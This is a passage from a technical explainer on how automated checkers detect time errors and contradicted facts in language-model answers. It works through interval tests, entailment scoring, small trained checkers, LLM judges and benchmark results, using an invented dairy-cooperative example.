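| Events in the wrong order | "Okafor succeeded Reyes" | Reyes succeeded Okafor |
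| Document's date taken for the event's date | "Milk volume fell 8% in 2026" | The report came out in 2026, but the fall was in 2025 |

Joined periods and outdated states are time smears in the strict sense. A wrong founding date is an ordinary contradicted fact, but a checker finds it by comparing the same dates, so it makes sense to check for all five errors together.

Published schemes usually have fewer categories. *CuraView* (2026), a checker for medical text, has one category for time, "time error", and gives the example of an admission date changed from 1/5 to 1/15. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which builds patient timelines from mental health records, scores invented dates in an event's description separately from mistakes in the event's date tag.

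A model can get the order of events wrong by treating the order of its source material as chronological. In *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo a list of wildfires from 2023, most of them without dates, and asked whether the North African fires were the earliest. It answered yes because those fires came first in the list.

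Storing a document's date and an event's date in separate fields makes them harder to confuse. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) describes a verification step that stores an announcement date and an occurrence date, and labels each report as, for example, scheduled, retrospective or predictive. If the Harlow record kept only the report's publication date, a checker would pass the incorrect "fell 8% in 2026" and flag a statement that gave the correct year.

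### From phrases to dates

Before it can compare anything, the checker needs every time in the same form:

1. Find the time expressions in the answer. These include dates and durations, words such as "former" and "now", and verb tenses, since "runs Harlow" makes a claim about the present.
2. Choose an anchor date for each relative expression. "Last year" in the answer counts back from the day of the answer, while "last year" in a supplied document counts back from the document's own date.
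3. Convert each expression into an interval. "2025" becomes 1 January to 31 December 2025.
4. Look up the validity interval of each matching fact in the fact record.
5. Compare the intervals.

A relative date copied exactly from a source can become wrong if its anchor, the date it is counted from, changes. Suppose a newspaper article from November 2025 says that Reyes took over "last year", meaning 2024. If the model repeats the phrase in March 2026, it will mean 2025.

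Language models are useful for finding such phrases and linking them to the right event, but ordinary code should do the arithmetic. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) describes a system in which a neural model finds "within five weeks" in a doctor's note and fixed rules count forward from the date of the visit. If a date is wrong, a person can tell, without rerunning the model, whether the model linked the wrong phrase or the rules converted it incorrectly.

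Rule-based programs such as HeidelTime and SUTime have long converted simple time expressions into dates. They have more trouble with phrases like "three months after Reyes took over", which require looking up another event first. In *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) have a language model translate such phrases into a few lines of code, built from a library of time operations, which is then run to get the date. They also used large models to produce training examples, and small models trained on those examples outperformed the large ones.

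Some expressions have no exact answer. Chen, Chen and Chen (2026), in *DeFuzzRAG*, sort vague wording into four types:

- broad dating, such as "summer of 1914" for 28 July 1914
- open-ended markers, such as "in the following years"
- indirect references to an event, such as "later that year the Bolsheviks seized power"
- coarse periods, such as "in the early 20th century" for 1911

Rewording passages and questions in these ways lowered the success rate of three search methods by 7% to 18%, so vague dates can also keep the right passage from reaching the checker. To fix this, Chen and colleagues use a small language model to guess the interval a vague date refers to, such as 1946 to 1949 for "a few years after the war". Their filter then keeps any passage whose interval overlaps the period in the question. This works for search, where a stray passage does little harm, but it is too lenient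 for a checker. In a search for Cold War events before 1975, the filter kept a passage comparing the Cold War with the Napoleonic era, because the passage's interval ran from 1799 to 1991.

### The interval test

Let *I*₁, …, *I*ₙ be the validity intervals of the facts that a sentence presents as true together, and let *T* be the time it claims, if it claims one. The shared period is the time when all the facts held:

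*S* = *I*₁ ∩ *I*₂ ∩ … ∩ *I*ₙ

The sentence is smeared if *S* is empty or *T* lies outside *S*. For the Okafor sentence, *I*₁ runs from 2019 to June 2024 and *I*₂ is the end of 2025. These are about 18 months apart, so *S* is empty and the checker raises a flag.

| Sentence | Shared period | Time claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Under Okafor its 365 staff handled less milk in 2025" | None | 2025 | Time smear |
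| "Under Okafor it had 410 staff at the end of 2022" | End of 2022 | End of 2022 | Pass |
| "Okafor ran Harlow in 2025" | 2019 to June 2024 | 2025 | Time smear |
| "Okafor ran Harlow in 2024" | 2019 to June 2024 | 2024 | Partly inside |

The last sentence is true for half the year. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, call a time *correct* for a fact if it lies completely within the fact's validity interval, *incorrect* if completely outside, and *transitional* if it straddles a boundary, as 2024 does here. Most readers would accept "Okafor ran Harlow in 2024" as shorthand, so a checker could attach a note to transitional cases and flag only incorrect ones.

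The test treats a headcount differently from a term of office. The record shows that Okafor was not in charge after June 2024, because Reyes was. But the headcount of 365 is a snapshot, so the record doesn't rule out that Harlow also had 365 employees at some point in 2020. If the answer had been only "Okafor once led a staff of 365", the shared period would still be empty, but the right verdict would be "absent". The full Okafor sentence is contradicted because it also includes the year 2025. A record should therefore mark which entries are snapshots, so that the checker doesn't report a missing measurement as a contradiction.

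To check a statement about order, such as "Okafor succeeded Reyes", the checker compares start dates. It doesn't look for an overlap between the two terms, because the statement doesn't imply that both people held the post at once. In this case Okafor's start date came first, which contradicts the statement.

### Why a matching year is weak evidence

A much simpler check asks only whether each year in the answer also occurs in the supplied documents. This is the basic mode of tempoeval's *Temporal Faithfulness*, a measure in an open software library for evaluating how systems handle time:

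score = (years in the answer that also occur in the documents) / (years in the answer)

The Okafor sentence contains one year, 2025, which appears in the record, so it scores 1/1. The check also makes the opposite error and gives low scores to correct sentences. "Harlow turned 30 in 2017" follows from the founding date, but it scores zero because 2017 is not in the record. The documentation describes any score below 0.5 as a sign of serious hallucination.

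The check can still catch a year that has no basis in the record, and it takes almost no compute. tempoeval also has a slower mode in which a language model judges each claim about time. The score is the average over all claims, with 1 for a supported claim, 0.5 for a partly supported one, and 0 for an unsupported or contradicted one. That mode could catch the Okafor error, since the judge can compare dates. But the judge might rate the sentence partly supported, because Okafor and the 365 staff are both in the record, and a score of 0.5 would narrowly avoid triggering a warning.

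### How well models place facts in time

Most published figures describe models making errors about time, not checkers finding them. Two of the larger tests ask models about facts from memory.

Li and colleagues built Drowzee, a program that takes dated facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. It combines them using a formal logic of time and generates yes-or-no questions whose answers it can compute. One question asks whether the television series *Ben 10* aired between one and three years after 2000. The series ran from 2005 to 2008, so the answer is no. Claude 3.5 gave the right dates, but then answered yes and said they fell between 2001 and 2003.

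Nine models had hallucination rates between 16.7% and 39.2% on 1,800 questions of this kind. Their rates were higher, 24.7% to 59.8%, on 7,200 questions that didn't involve reasoning about time, so the experiment doesn't show that time is unusually hard for models. The models did worst on questions about whether something happened at any point in a period, throughout it, or until another event began. Odd wording may partly explain this, because the question templates use "globally" to mean "throughout the period".

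Drowzee extracts statements from the model's explanation and compares them with the expected facts, counting a similarity below 0.8 as a hallucination. An unusual but correct explanation could therefore raise the error rate. Li and colleagues estimate that 99.6% of these hallucination verdicts are right, but they based this estimate on the same 270 responses that they used to choose the threshold. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old.

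Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested 18 models with a dataset called TimeStress, which contains 2,003 well-known facts from Wikidata and about 521,000 statements. The test compares statements that differ only in their dates. For example, one statement is "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama", and the other replaces 2011 with 1998. A model passes if it gives the answer a higher probability with the correct year than with the wrong one. The five most reliable models passed 72% to 83% of these comparisons.

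The preprint reports that the best model placed only 6% of facts correctly in every comparison, while the abstract that Ammar Khodja and colleagues published in August 2025 puts the figure at 11%. A single failure disqualifies a fact, so models could still be right most of the time. It is more worrying that, among facts a model almost always placed correctly, 28% of the wrong dates it preferred were far from the right period. For someone who held a post from 2010 to 2020, "far" would mean before 2005 or after 2025. When a model placed a fact perfectly at one level of detail, such as years, it failed at another, such as months or exact days, in 38% of cases.

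These results measure what a model remembers. A model that can't remember when Okafor was in charge may still do well when given the record, so tests of faithfulness need to supply the dates.

### What dates in the evidence change

*Concept-Grounded Attention* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, September 2026) includes such a test, using 211 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark built on dated conversations between a user and an assistant. In 78 of the questions, a later conversation updates a fact from an earlier one. The other 133 require ordering or relating events. Each model received the same four passages for a question, with or without dates. The table also includes a version that kept only passages from the latest conversation, and one in which a program tried to mark each fact as current or superseded.

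| Model | No dates | Dates | Latest conversation only | Marked current or superseded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flan-t5-large | 25.1% | 37.9% | 37.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.2% | 59.2% | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.8% | 65.9% | 44.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 122B | 40.8% | 61.1% | 40.8% | 59.7% |

Adding dates raised accuracy by 12.8 to 25.1 percentage points, a large gain for such a simple change, but even the best model with plain dates got about a third of the questions wrong. One of the tested models, gpt-oss-120b, also graded the answers, which may have slightly raised its own score.

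Marking facts as superseded did not reliably improve results. The program grouped statements by similar wording, so it often failed to match differently worded versions of the same fact. For instance, it might not link "410 employees" with "a workforce of 365", and would then treat both as current. Keeping only the latest conversation helped the three larger models little, because questions about the order of events also require the earlier material.

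Not every date in the evidence helps. In October 2026, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) showed how a misleading one can change an answer in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*. They distinguish three dates:

- the question date, which is the time the question asks about
- the revision timestamp, which records when somebody saved that version of the page
- the collection date, which records when a program fetched it

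In one example, an older version of a Wikipedia page lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and a newer version lists him with the Boston Bruins. The question is about 16 July 2025, when both versions already existed, so the correct answer is the Bruins. A program can fetch an old version at any time, so the collection date should make no difference.

The researchers gave five open-weight models an older and a newer version of each of 595 pages, with correct revision timestamps. At first, the newer version carried the question date as its collection date, and the older version carried the following day. In a second condition, they swapped only the two collection dates, which lowered the share of correct answers by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B's share fell from 77.1% to 28.3% as the model switched to the outdated answer.

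Telling the models not to choose by collection time didn't solve the problem. On a separate set of 128 pages, the losses were still 37.9 to 50.8 points. The effect didn't depend on memory either, since invented companies produced losses of more than 90 points. Letting Qwen3.5 reason before answering cut its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. Two much stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were barely affected on the Wikipedia pages. The researchers assigned the collection dates themselves instead of taking them from real logs. Swapping dates far from the question date had much smaller effects.

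Oh and colleagues tested models that answer questions rather than judge answers. But an LLM judge reads the same kind of evidence, so it is sensible to leave collection dates out of its prompt, at least for smaller models. Code can still use the record's compilation date to decide whether an open-ended fact is recent enough.

### Keeping earlier versions of a fact

Deleting the old entry whenever a fact changes would remove some of this confusion, but the checker needs old entries to verify claims about the past. Without Okafor's entry, it could not confirm who ran Harlow in 2022.

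Wikidata stores start and end dates for many facts, which is why TimeStress could use it. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the dated histories of 1,342 facts from the same source. These histories show whether a wrong answer used to be right or was never right. An editor might want the same distinction, since an outdated claim like "Okafor runs Harlow" needs updating, while an invented chief executive needs removing.

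Wikipedia's page histories are less precise because a revision timestamp shows when somebody edited the page, which may be days or months after the fact changed. Using it as the start of a validity interval repeats the error of treating a document's date as the event's date.

When two documents disagree and neither has clear dates, the checker must decide whether the fact changed or one document is wrong. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels each fact as past, current, in transition or of unknown status. If a 2015 guideline recommends 50 mg of a drug and a 2026 guideline recommends 100 mg, it searches for text that connects the two, such as a named revision or a new study. If it finds enough evidence of a real change, it keeps both doses as history. If no explanation has enough support, it marks the conflict as unresolved.

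The system improved accuracy much more on questions about changes and past states than on questions about the present. Its accuracy on historical questions was 79.1%, compared with 48.2% for a standard system that passed the retrieved documents directly to the model. On questions about changes, it was 76.8% against 42.0%, and on current facts 82.5% against 70.5%. Part of the gain may come from leaving some questions unanswered, because the system answered 82.7% of them while the standard one answered them all.

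### How well checkers find these errors

There is much less evidence about checkers. *LongNovel* (2026) is one of the few tests that report a result for temporal errors specifically. Its test set contains 600 summaries of passages from Chinese and English novels, with passages of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half the summaries contain errors, which fall into eight kinds. Temporal errors were among the hardest to find. GPT-5.2-chat had a recall of 36.25% on them, and MiniCheck-7B, a small fact-checking model, had a recall of zero.

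MiniCheck-7B's score of zero probably reflects a general failure on long texts. Even on the shortest passages, its *balanced accuracy* (the average of its success rates on flawed and sound summaries) was exactly 0.5, the score it would get by giving every summary the same verdict. GPT-5.2-chat reached 0.785 on those passages, so its low recall on temporal errors is more informative. The checkers in this test also raised false flags, often by mistaking a rewording or the omission of a minor detail for an error.

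A novel is hard to check because the reader has to infer many dates from the plot. Recall might be higher on company records, which usually state their dates. Checkers also did poorly on the reordered stories of Zheng and colleagues, but those were fiction too.

Another kind of checker looks for outdated knowledge inside the model. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* describes a probe that uses a model's activations to predict whether a fact has changed since the model's training data ended. It separated changed from unchanged facts with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.71 for a probe for correctness and 0.54 for one for uncertainty. However, the probe scores the fact rather than the sentence the model writes. Suppose Harlow changed its chief executive after a model's training ended. The probe should give that fact a high score even if the model reads the record and correctly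 names Reyes. A system that flagged every high score would be wrong whenever the supplied facts had already corrected the model.

Better tests are starting to appear. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark based on customs documents that change over time, includes 498 items in which a model must decide whether a statement is accurate and, if not, find and correct the changed value. Two customs experts reviewed the items, and 95.6% of the ratings were fully correct before repairs. Without those repairs, mistakes in the purpose-built answer key would have counted against a checker that was right.

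None of these studies ran an interval test on ordinary model answers and counted the false flags. The test's logic is sound if the intervals are right and the sentence presents the facts as true at the same time. How often both conditions hold in practice is unknown.

### Sound sentences that look wrong

The most basic false positive comes from treating everything in a sentence as simultaneous. "Ines Okafor, the former chief executive, criticised the job cuts of 2025" mentions Okafor's job and a later year, but "former" marks the job as already over. A checker that intersects all the intervals in the sentence will find no shared period and wrongly flag it. The checker needs to group facts by the time the sentence gives them, using words such as "under", "while", "former" and "since". An LLM judge can help with the grouping, and code can then compare the dates.

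A company's 2025 financial year may begin in April 2024. If Harlow's did, the sentence "Harlow began its 2025 financial year under Okafor" would be true, but a checker that read 2025 as a calendar year would flag it. The record should store the start and end dates of each financial year.

**Time zones and date formats.** The older revision of the Jordan Harris page has a timestamp of 01:23 on 30 August 2024 in universal time, when it was still the evening of 29 August in New York. Allowing a one-day difference prevents most flags caused by time zones, but is too loose where the exact day matters, as with a legal deadline. Date formats cause larger differences, since an admission on "1/5" is in January to an American reader and in May to a British one.

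A program that defines "the late 1980s" as 1988 and 1989 will flag the phrase when it describes Harlow's founding in 1987, though few readers would object. Generous boundaries are better, because editors are rarely looking for years that are slightly too early or late. For "recently" and "in the following years", returning no verdict is often better than inventing a boundary.

Writers often describe past events in the present tense, a device called the **historical present**. In "It is the end of 2022. Okafor is chief executive and Harlow has 410 staff", the claims about Okafor and Harlow are both correct for that date. If the splitter separates the second sentence from the first, the checker will treat both claims as being about today and flag them. A date set by an earlier sentence should therefore stay attached to the claims that follow, and an explicit date should override the tense of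 the verb.

An answer based on one edition of a document can look wrong when checked against another, as happened in the cardiology audit by Masimov and colleagues. Storing the edition with each fact makes flags raised for this reason easier to recognise.

**Facts with no stated end.** The Harlow record doesn't cover dates after 1 March 2026. If a model writes "Reyes runs Harlow" in December 2026, a strict checker will flag the statement, although it may well still be true. A lenient checker that treats the interval as endless won't detect a change of chief executive. TimeStress doesn't help with this problem because it includes only facts with both a start and an end date.

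A reasonable compromise is to give each type of fact a period after which the record counts as stale. A founding date never needs one, but a chief executive's name might need checking after a few months and a headcount after a year. After that, the checker can label the claim "last confirmed on 1 March 2026", giving the editor a date to check without marking the sentence as false.

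## Detecting statements the supplied facts contradict

The claim that a private investor owns Harlow contains no date, unknown name or attribution to check. To catch it, a checker has to compare its meaning with the supplied fact that 212 member farms own the cooperative, and determine that the two can't both be true.

### How an entailment model scores two texts

An entailment model takes two texts, usually a sentence from the supplied facts and a claim from the answer. It returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the first text establishes the second, that it contradicts the second, and that it does neither, which researchers call "neutral". Developers train these models on large collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled.

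For the Harlow answer, the scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Claim | Closest supplied fact | Supports | Contradicts | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow dates from the late 1980s | Founded in 1987 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| A private investor owns Harlow | 212 member farms own it | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Harlow runs a plant at Brightwater | None about plants | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

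A check for low support flags both the investor and Brightwater, but a check for high contradiction flags only the investor. Because the first tests faithfulness in general and the second finds contradicted facts, each flag should show which check raised it.

The model's training can blur this difference. SNLI, an early training set, consists of image captions. If one caption puts a scene in a kitchen and another puts the same scene in a garden, one of them must be wrong. But a company can have plants in two towns. If a supplied fact puts a Harlow plant in another town, a model trained on captions might report that it contradicts a statement that Harlow has a plant in Brightwater.

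### Combining scores from many sentences

Entailment models trained on single sentences often perform poorly on whole documents. In an example from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a model was given a whole four-sentence document and a whole three-sentence summary together. It assigned a probability of 0.91 that the document supported the summary, even though nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

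Their solution was to score every pair of sentences separately, 12 pairs in this case. If *E*ᵢⱼ is the probability that document sentence *i* supports summary sentence *j*, then:

support(*j*) = the highest *E*ᵢⱼ over all document sentences *i*

summary score = the average of support(*j*) over all summary sentences

The three summary sentences had support values of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The separate values are more useful for flagging than the average, because the 0.04 shows which sentence is wrong.

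When only the highest score counts, one mistaken high score can make a false sentence pass as supported. Laban and colleagues therefore trained a second version that uses the full distribution of scores for each summary sentence. Its balanced accuracy over six datasets was 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simple version.

Checking a claim against more sentences raises the chance of a false contradiction. If a document has 200 sentences and each has a 1% chance of wrongly appearing to contradict a sound claim, the chance of at least one false contradiction is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, assuming the errors are independent. They aren't, so the true figure will differ, but it makes sense to select the sentences on the same subject as the claim first and look for contradictions only among them.

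Laban and colleagues also tested each of the three probabilities alone. Balanced accuracy was 74.4% using only support, 72.5% using only contradiction and 71.2% using only the neutral score. The test labelled summaries only as consistent or inconsistent, so it didn't measure whether a high contradiction score marked a real contradiction or just a missing fact. The similar accuracies therefore don't show that support and contradiction are nearly interchangeable.

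### Small trained checkers

By 2024, researchers were training small models to check generated text. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes one with 770 million parameters. It takes a supplied document and one sentence from the answer, and returns a score. A sentence that scores above 0.5 counts as supported.

The researchers needed training examples in which a checker had to combine information from several sentences, so they had GPT-4 write them. For the claim "Okafor led Harlow when it had 410 employees", GPT-4 would write one sentence about Okafor's term and another dating the headcount, then build a document around the two. Leaving out either sentence produces a similar document that no longer supports the claim. The researchers also created examples by deleting sentences from real documents. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 more from an existing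 entailment dataset.

On a test set of about 13,000 claims, the small model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the whole set cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

MiniCheck gives the same verdict to claims the documents contradict and claims they don't mention, because contradictions were rare in its test data. It would therefore give the investor and Brightwater the same label. Given several documents, it accepts a claim if any one of them supports it. If the annual report put the fall in milk volume at 8% and another document at 3%, MiniCheck could accept either figure without revealing the conflict.

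### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the claim, the supplied text and a set of instructions, and writes a verdict. The instructions can change the verdict even when the facts stay the same. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a prompt that counts an answer as unfaithful only if it clearly contradicts the supplied text, or if it goes beyond that text in a task that requires sticking to it, such as a summary. Mentioning the Brightwater plant would be an error in a summary but could pass in a reply to a general question about dairies.

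A prompt for detecting contradicted facts should let the judge choose between supported, contradicted and unknown, as in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026). The researchers kept "unknown" so that the judge would not penalise claims that the material can't settle. When it checks against a text, their judge must also cite the supporting words, which an ordinary search can then verify. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced another method, FaithJudge, because trained detectors and judges without examples still struggled. FaithJudge gives the judge examples of errors that people have marked.

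The cost of a judge depends mostly on the model. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that picks an answer from a fixed list and attaches a probability but writes no text. Both judged the same 495 claims. Both were told to use only the supplied evidence and to reject a claim if any important part was missing, contradicted, exaggerated or wrong about a number or date.

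| | Jev 1.13.0 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims passed | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| Supported claims flagged | 18.2% | 26.6% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.048 | $8.93 |

Jev passed many more unsupported claims than Astra, a result that Do Rosario and Atef stress. The third row of their published counts also shows that Jev had a lower rate of false flags. About 74% of Jev's flags were right, against 68% of Astra's, in a sample where 40% of the claims were unsupported. Astra is the better choice if catching errors matters most, and Jev is better if saving an editor's time matters more.

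They also tried accepting Jev's verdict when its confidence was high and sending the other claims to Astra. This cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims and had a balanced accuracy of 74.1%, about the same as Astra alone, but it passed 19.2% of unsupported claims. Sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random worked just as well, so the results did not show that Jev's confidence helped choose which claims to send.

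### Where the best checkers stand

The test set from the MiniCheck study grew into LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark with 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. People labelled each claim as supported or not supported by a document. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* once ranked a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model first. By 15 November 2026, decision models held the top five places, with scores from 78.5% to 79.5%. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max was first and Cloudflare's Clef was second.

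Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.5% in *GauntletScore* for a system that their company sells. The system combines three models and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree. The 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the system is level with the best published one.

Progress on this benchmark has been slow. On the ten datasets in the original version, nimble-v4-max averages about 78%, only three points above GPT-4's score in 2024. The datasets may be part of the reason. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 scored 59.2%, and the leading systems now score between 59.0% and 60.6%. Such different models may score about the same because the labels are unreliable or the documents don't contain enough to settle the claims.

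A balanced accuracy near 80% can also come with many false flags. The benchmark's largest dataset, drawn from RAGTruth, contains 16,371 claims, of which only about 8% are unsupported. GauntletScore caught 90.8% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 15.1% of the supported ones. It therefore made about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false ones, so only about one flag in three was correct. One of its component models, used alone, caught fewer unsupported claims (78.9%), but nearly half its flags were correct.

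Requiring two models to agree reduces false flags. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore kept 82.5% of supported claims, while the strictest of its three models kept 79.7% on its own. GauntletScore also caught slightly fewer unsupported claims than that model, 77.5% compared with 79.5%.

Checkers with similar average scores may still disagree about individual answers. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found that five leading checkers were inconsistent with each other and biased against answers that were heavily paraphrased or used distant parts of a document. LLM-AggreFact's two labels also don't distinguish statements the source contradicts from statements it doesn't mention.

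### Asking whether a claim can be verified and whether it can be refuted

A checker can ask in one prompt whether the supplied facts establish a claim and in another whether they rule it out, instead of asking for a single verdict. The two yes-or-no answers give four possible outcomes. In the last row, milk volume fell 3% according to a second document.

| Claim | Established? | Ruled out? | Outcome |
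|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow dates from the late 1980s | Yes | No | Supported |
| A private investor owns Harlow | No | Yes | Contradicted |
| Harlow runs a plant at Brightwater | No | No | Absent |
| Milk volume fell 8% | Yes | Yes | Conflicting |

A single true-or-false question allows only two labels, and neither fits the last two claims. Subtracting a contradiction score from a support score, as Oukelmoun and colleagues do, also hides the difference between conflicting evidence and a lack of evidence. The claim about Harlow's 365 staff scored −0.02 under this method, with strong evidence on both sides. A claim with 0.01 for support and 0.03 for contradiction would get the same score with almost no evidence on either side. Keeping the two scores separate preserves this information and requires no extra computation.

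Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, tested the two-question method on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models judged answers to factual questions from memory, with no supplied documents. On one benchmark, SimpleQA, the three larger models gave these results:

- verified only: 22.8%
- refuted only: 35.7%
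- both verified and refuted: 31.0%
- neither: 10.6%

Half the answers in the test were correct. The method gave a definite verdict only for the first two outcomes, about 58% of the cases. Its F1 on those cases (averaged over true and false answers) was 0.736, compared with 0.657 for a single true-or-false question on all the cases. Some of that gain probably comes from leaving out difficult cases. Scoring the single question on the same 58% would be a fairer comparison, but Allen and colleagues don't report that score.

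In one version of the test, GPT models both verified and refuted 59.0% of the answers, while Claude models did so for 19.6%. A model that tends to answer yes to either question will report many conflicts that don't exist. When documents are supplied, a checker can reduce these false reports by requiring a quotation for each "yes". If the model can't quote one passage that supports the claim and another that contradicts it, the conflict probably comes from the model rather than the documents.

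Using two prompts also takes longer. Allen and colleagues say the method takes roughly twice as long as a single question, but their timings for the larger models on SimpleQA show it taking closer to three times as long, at 32.8 seconds against 12.3. To save time, a checker could use the second prompt only for claims it is about to flag.

### Comparing different kinds of content

A general similarity score, which measures how much two texts have in common, is a poor way to find contradictions because changing one word can reverse a fact. The table below uses the simplest such score, the share of words in the answer that also appear in the supplied text. The supplied texts are new, invented examples, except for the milk figure and the statement by Reyes.

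| Content | Supplied text | Wrong answer | Words matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Milk volume fell 8% in 2025 | Milk volume fell 80% in 2025 | 5 of 6 |
| Negation | Reyes said Harlow would keep all its plants open | Reyes said Harlow would not keep all its plants open | 9 of 10 |
| Quantifier | Only some member farms sell organic milk | All member farms sell organic milk | 5 of 6 |
| Who did what | Marta Lind criticised Paul Reyes | Paul Reyes criticised Marta Lind | 5 of 5 |
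| Strength of recommendation | Farms may vaccinate calves before sale | Farms must vaccinate calves before sale | 5 of 6 |

By contrast, "Dairy output dropped by eight percent during 2025" correctly paraphrases the first fact, but only one of its eight words appears in that fact. A score that compares meanings would recognise the paraphrase, but it could also rate the wrong sentences highly because they are about the same people and events as the original. Each kind of content therefore needs its own comparison.

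For numbers, a program can extract the value, the unit, the thing measured and the date, convert the units and compare the results. It needs all four parts. For example, if Harlow's market share dropped from 10% to 8%, it fell by two percentage points, or by 20%, but not by 2%. The program also needs a tolerance for rounding, which is harder than it sounds. GauntletScore has a rule that compares numbers after its models have assessed a claim. Where this rule decided the verdict, it caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones, so nearly four in five of its flags were false. The models had probably already caught the obvious number errors, leaving the rule with difficult cases. Even so, a number mismatch is better used as a reason to check the claim again than as a verdict.

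Negation often appears without the word "not", as in "denied", "failed to" or "without". Its scope also affects the meaning. "Harlow won't keep all its plants open" allows some to stay open, while "Harlow will keep none of its plants open" does not. One way to test an entailment model is to have it score a claim and its opposite against the same text. If the model scores both as supported, it has failed to account for the negation.

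When a quantifier changes, the direction of the change matters. "All farms sell organic milk" establishes that some do, but "some farms sell organic milk" neither establishes nor strictly rules out that all do. Without the word "only", the correct verdict for the table's example would therefore be "absent". *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses similar one-way pairs, such as "whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol", which establishes "whiskey contains alcohol" but not the reverse. Many similarity scores give the same value in both directions, so they can't represent this difference.

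To check who did what to whom, the program must compare the roles in each sentence instead of the names. "Reyes was criticised by Lind" should pass, even though the supplied text has the names in the opposite order. Swapped roles are also easy to overlook in long texts. Among the LLM-AggreFact summaries of news articles, GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 with unsupported content, while one of its models, given each summary whole, caught 21. Most of the errors that only the full system caught were swapped sides, wrong times or quantities, or a writer the article never names. AI agents did this error analysis, and no person checked it.

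For recommendations, a checker can put the wording on a scale, such as "must", "should", "may", "should not" and "must not", and require the answer to be on the same step as the source. Checking only for logical contradictions is too lenient. If a guideline says that doctors must give a drug, it follows that they may, but an answer that says only "may" would mislead a doctor. Words such as "recommended" and "advised" can share a step unless the source assigns them different grades.

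Few benchmarks report results for each type of error. *InFi-Check* (2026) provides 519 manually verified samples for testing whether a checker can classify errors by type, but that leaves few samples for each type.

### Claims the model already believes

A language model may accept a claim because it learned the claim in training, even when the supplied text doesn't support it. McKenna and colleagues call this *attestation bias*. They first asked each model whether a statement was true, false or unknown. They then gave the model a premise and asked whether the same statement followed from it.

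In one example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" establishes that Bush is a politician from Texas. The researchers replaced this premise with "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't establish that. They made similar random replacements throughout the dataset, so almost every "yes" was now an error. In a manual check, about 10% of the new premises established the conclusion by chance.

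The models were about twice as likely to say wrongly that a premise supported a conclusion when they already rated the conclusion as true (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). GPT-4 made the same kind of error. The models also tended to answer "yes" when the conclusion used more common wording than the premise. This often gives the right answer, because specific words such as "sprint" are rarer than general ones such as "run", but it relies on word frequency rather than meaning.

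A follow-up, *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024), tried to use the bias instead of removing it. The method replaces the original premise with several similar ones that the model rates as true, then combines the model's answers about the matching conclusions. This made two models more accurate and less prone to the bias.

More recent work suggests that the bias has become much weaker in some models. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 models to grade answers against a reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a wrong name or term. The judge now had to accept an answer that matched the replacement and reject one that matched the original. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, accuracy changed as follows:

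| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset. The gap between the two Qwen versions suggests that reasoning before the verdict helps. Larger models were not consistently better, and neither detailed instructions nor worked examples fixed the problem. Plausible replacements usually caused smaller losses than random ones, which can be absurd, such as naming someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper. Lee and colleagues tested the grading of short factual answers, which is simpler than checking a claim against a document, so their figures may not apply to that task.

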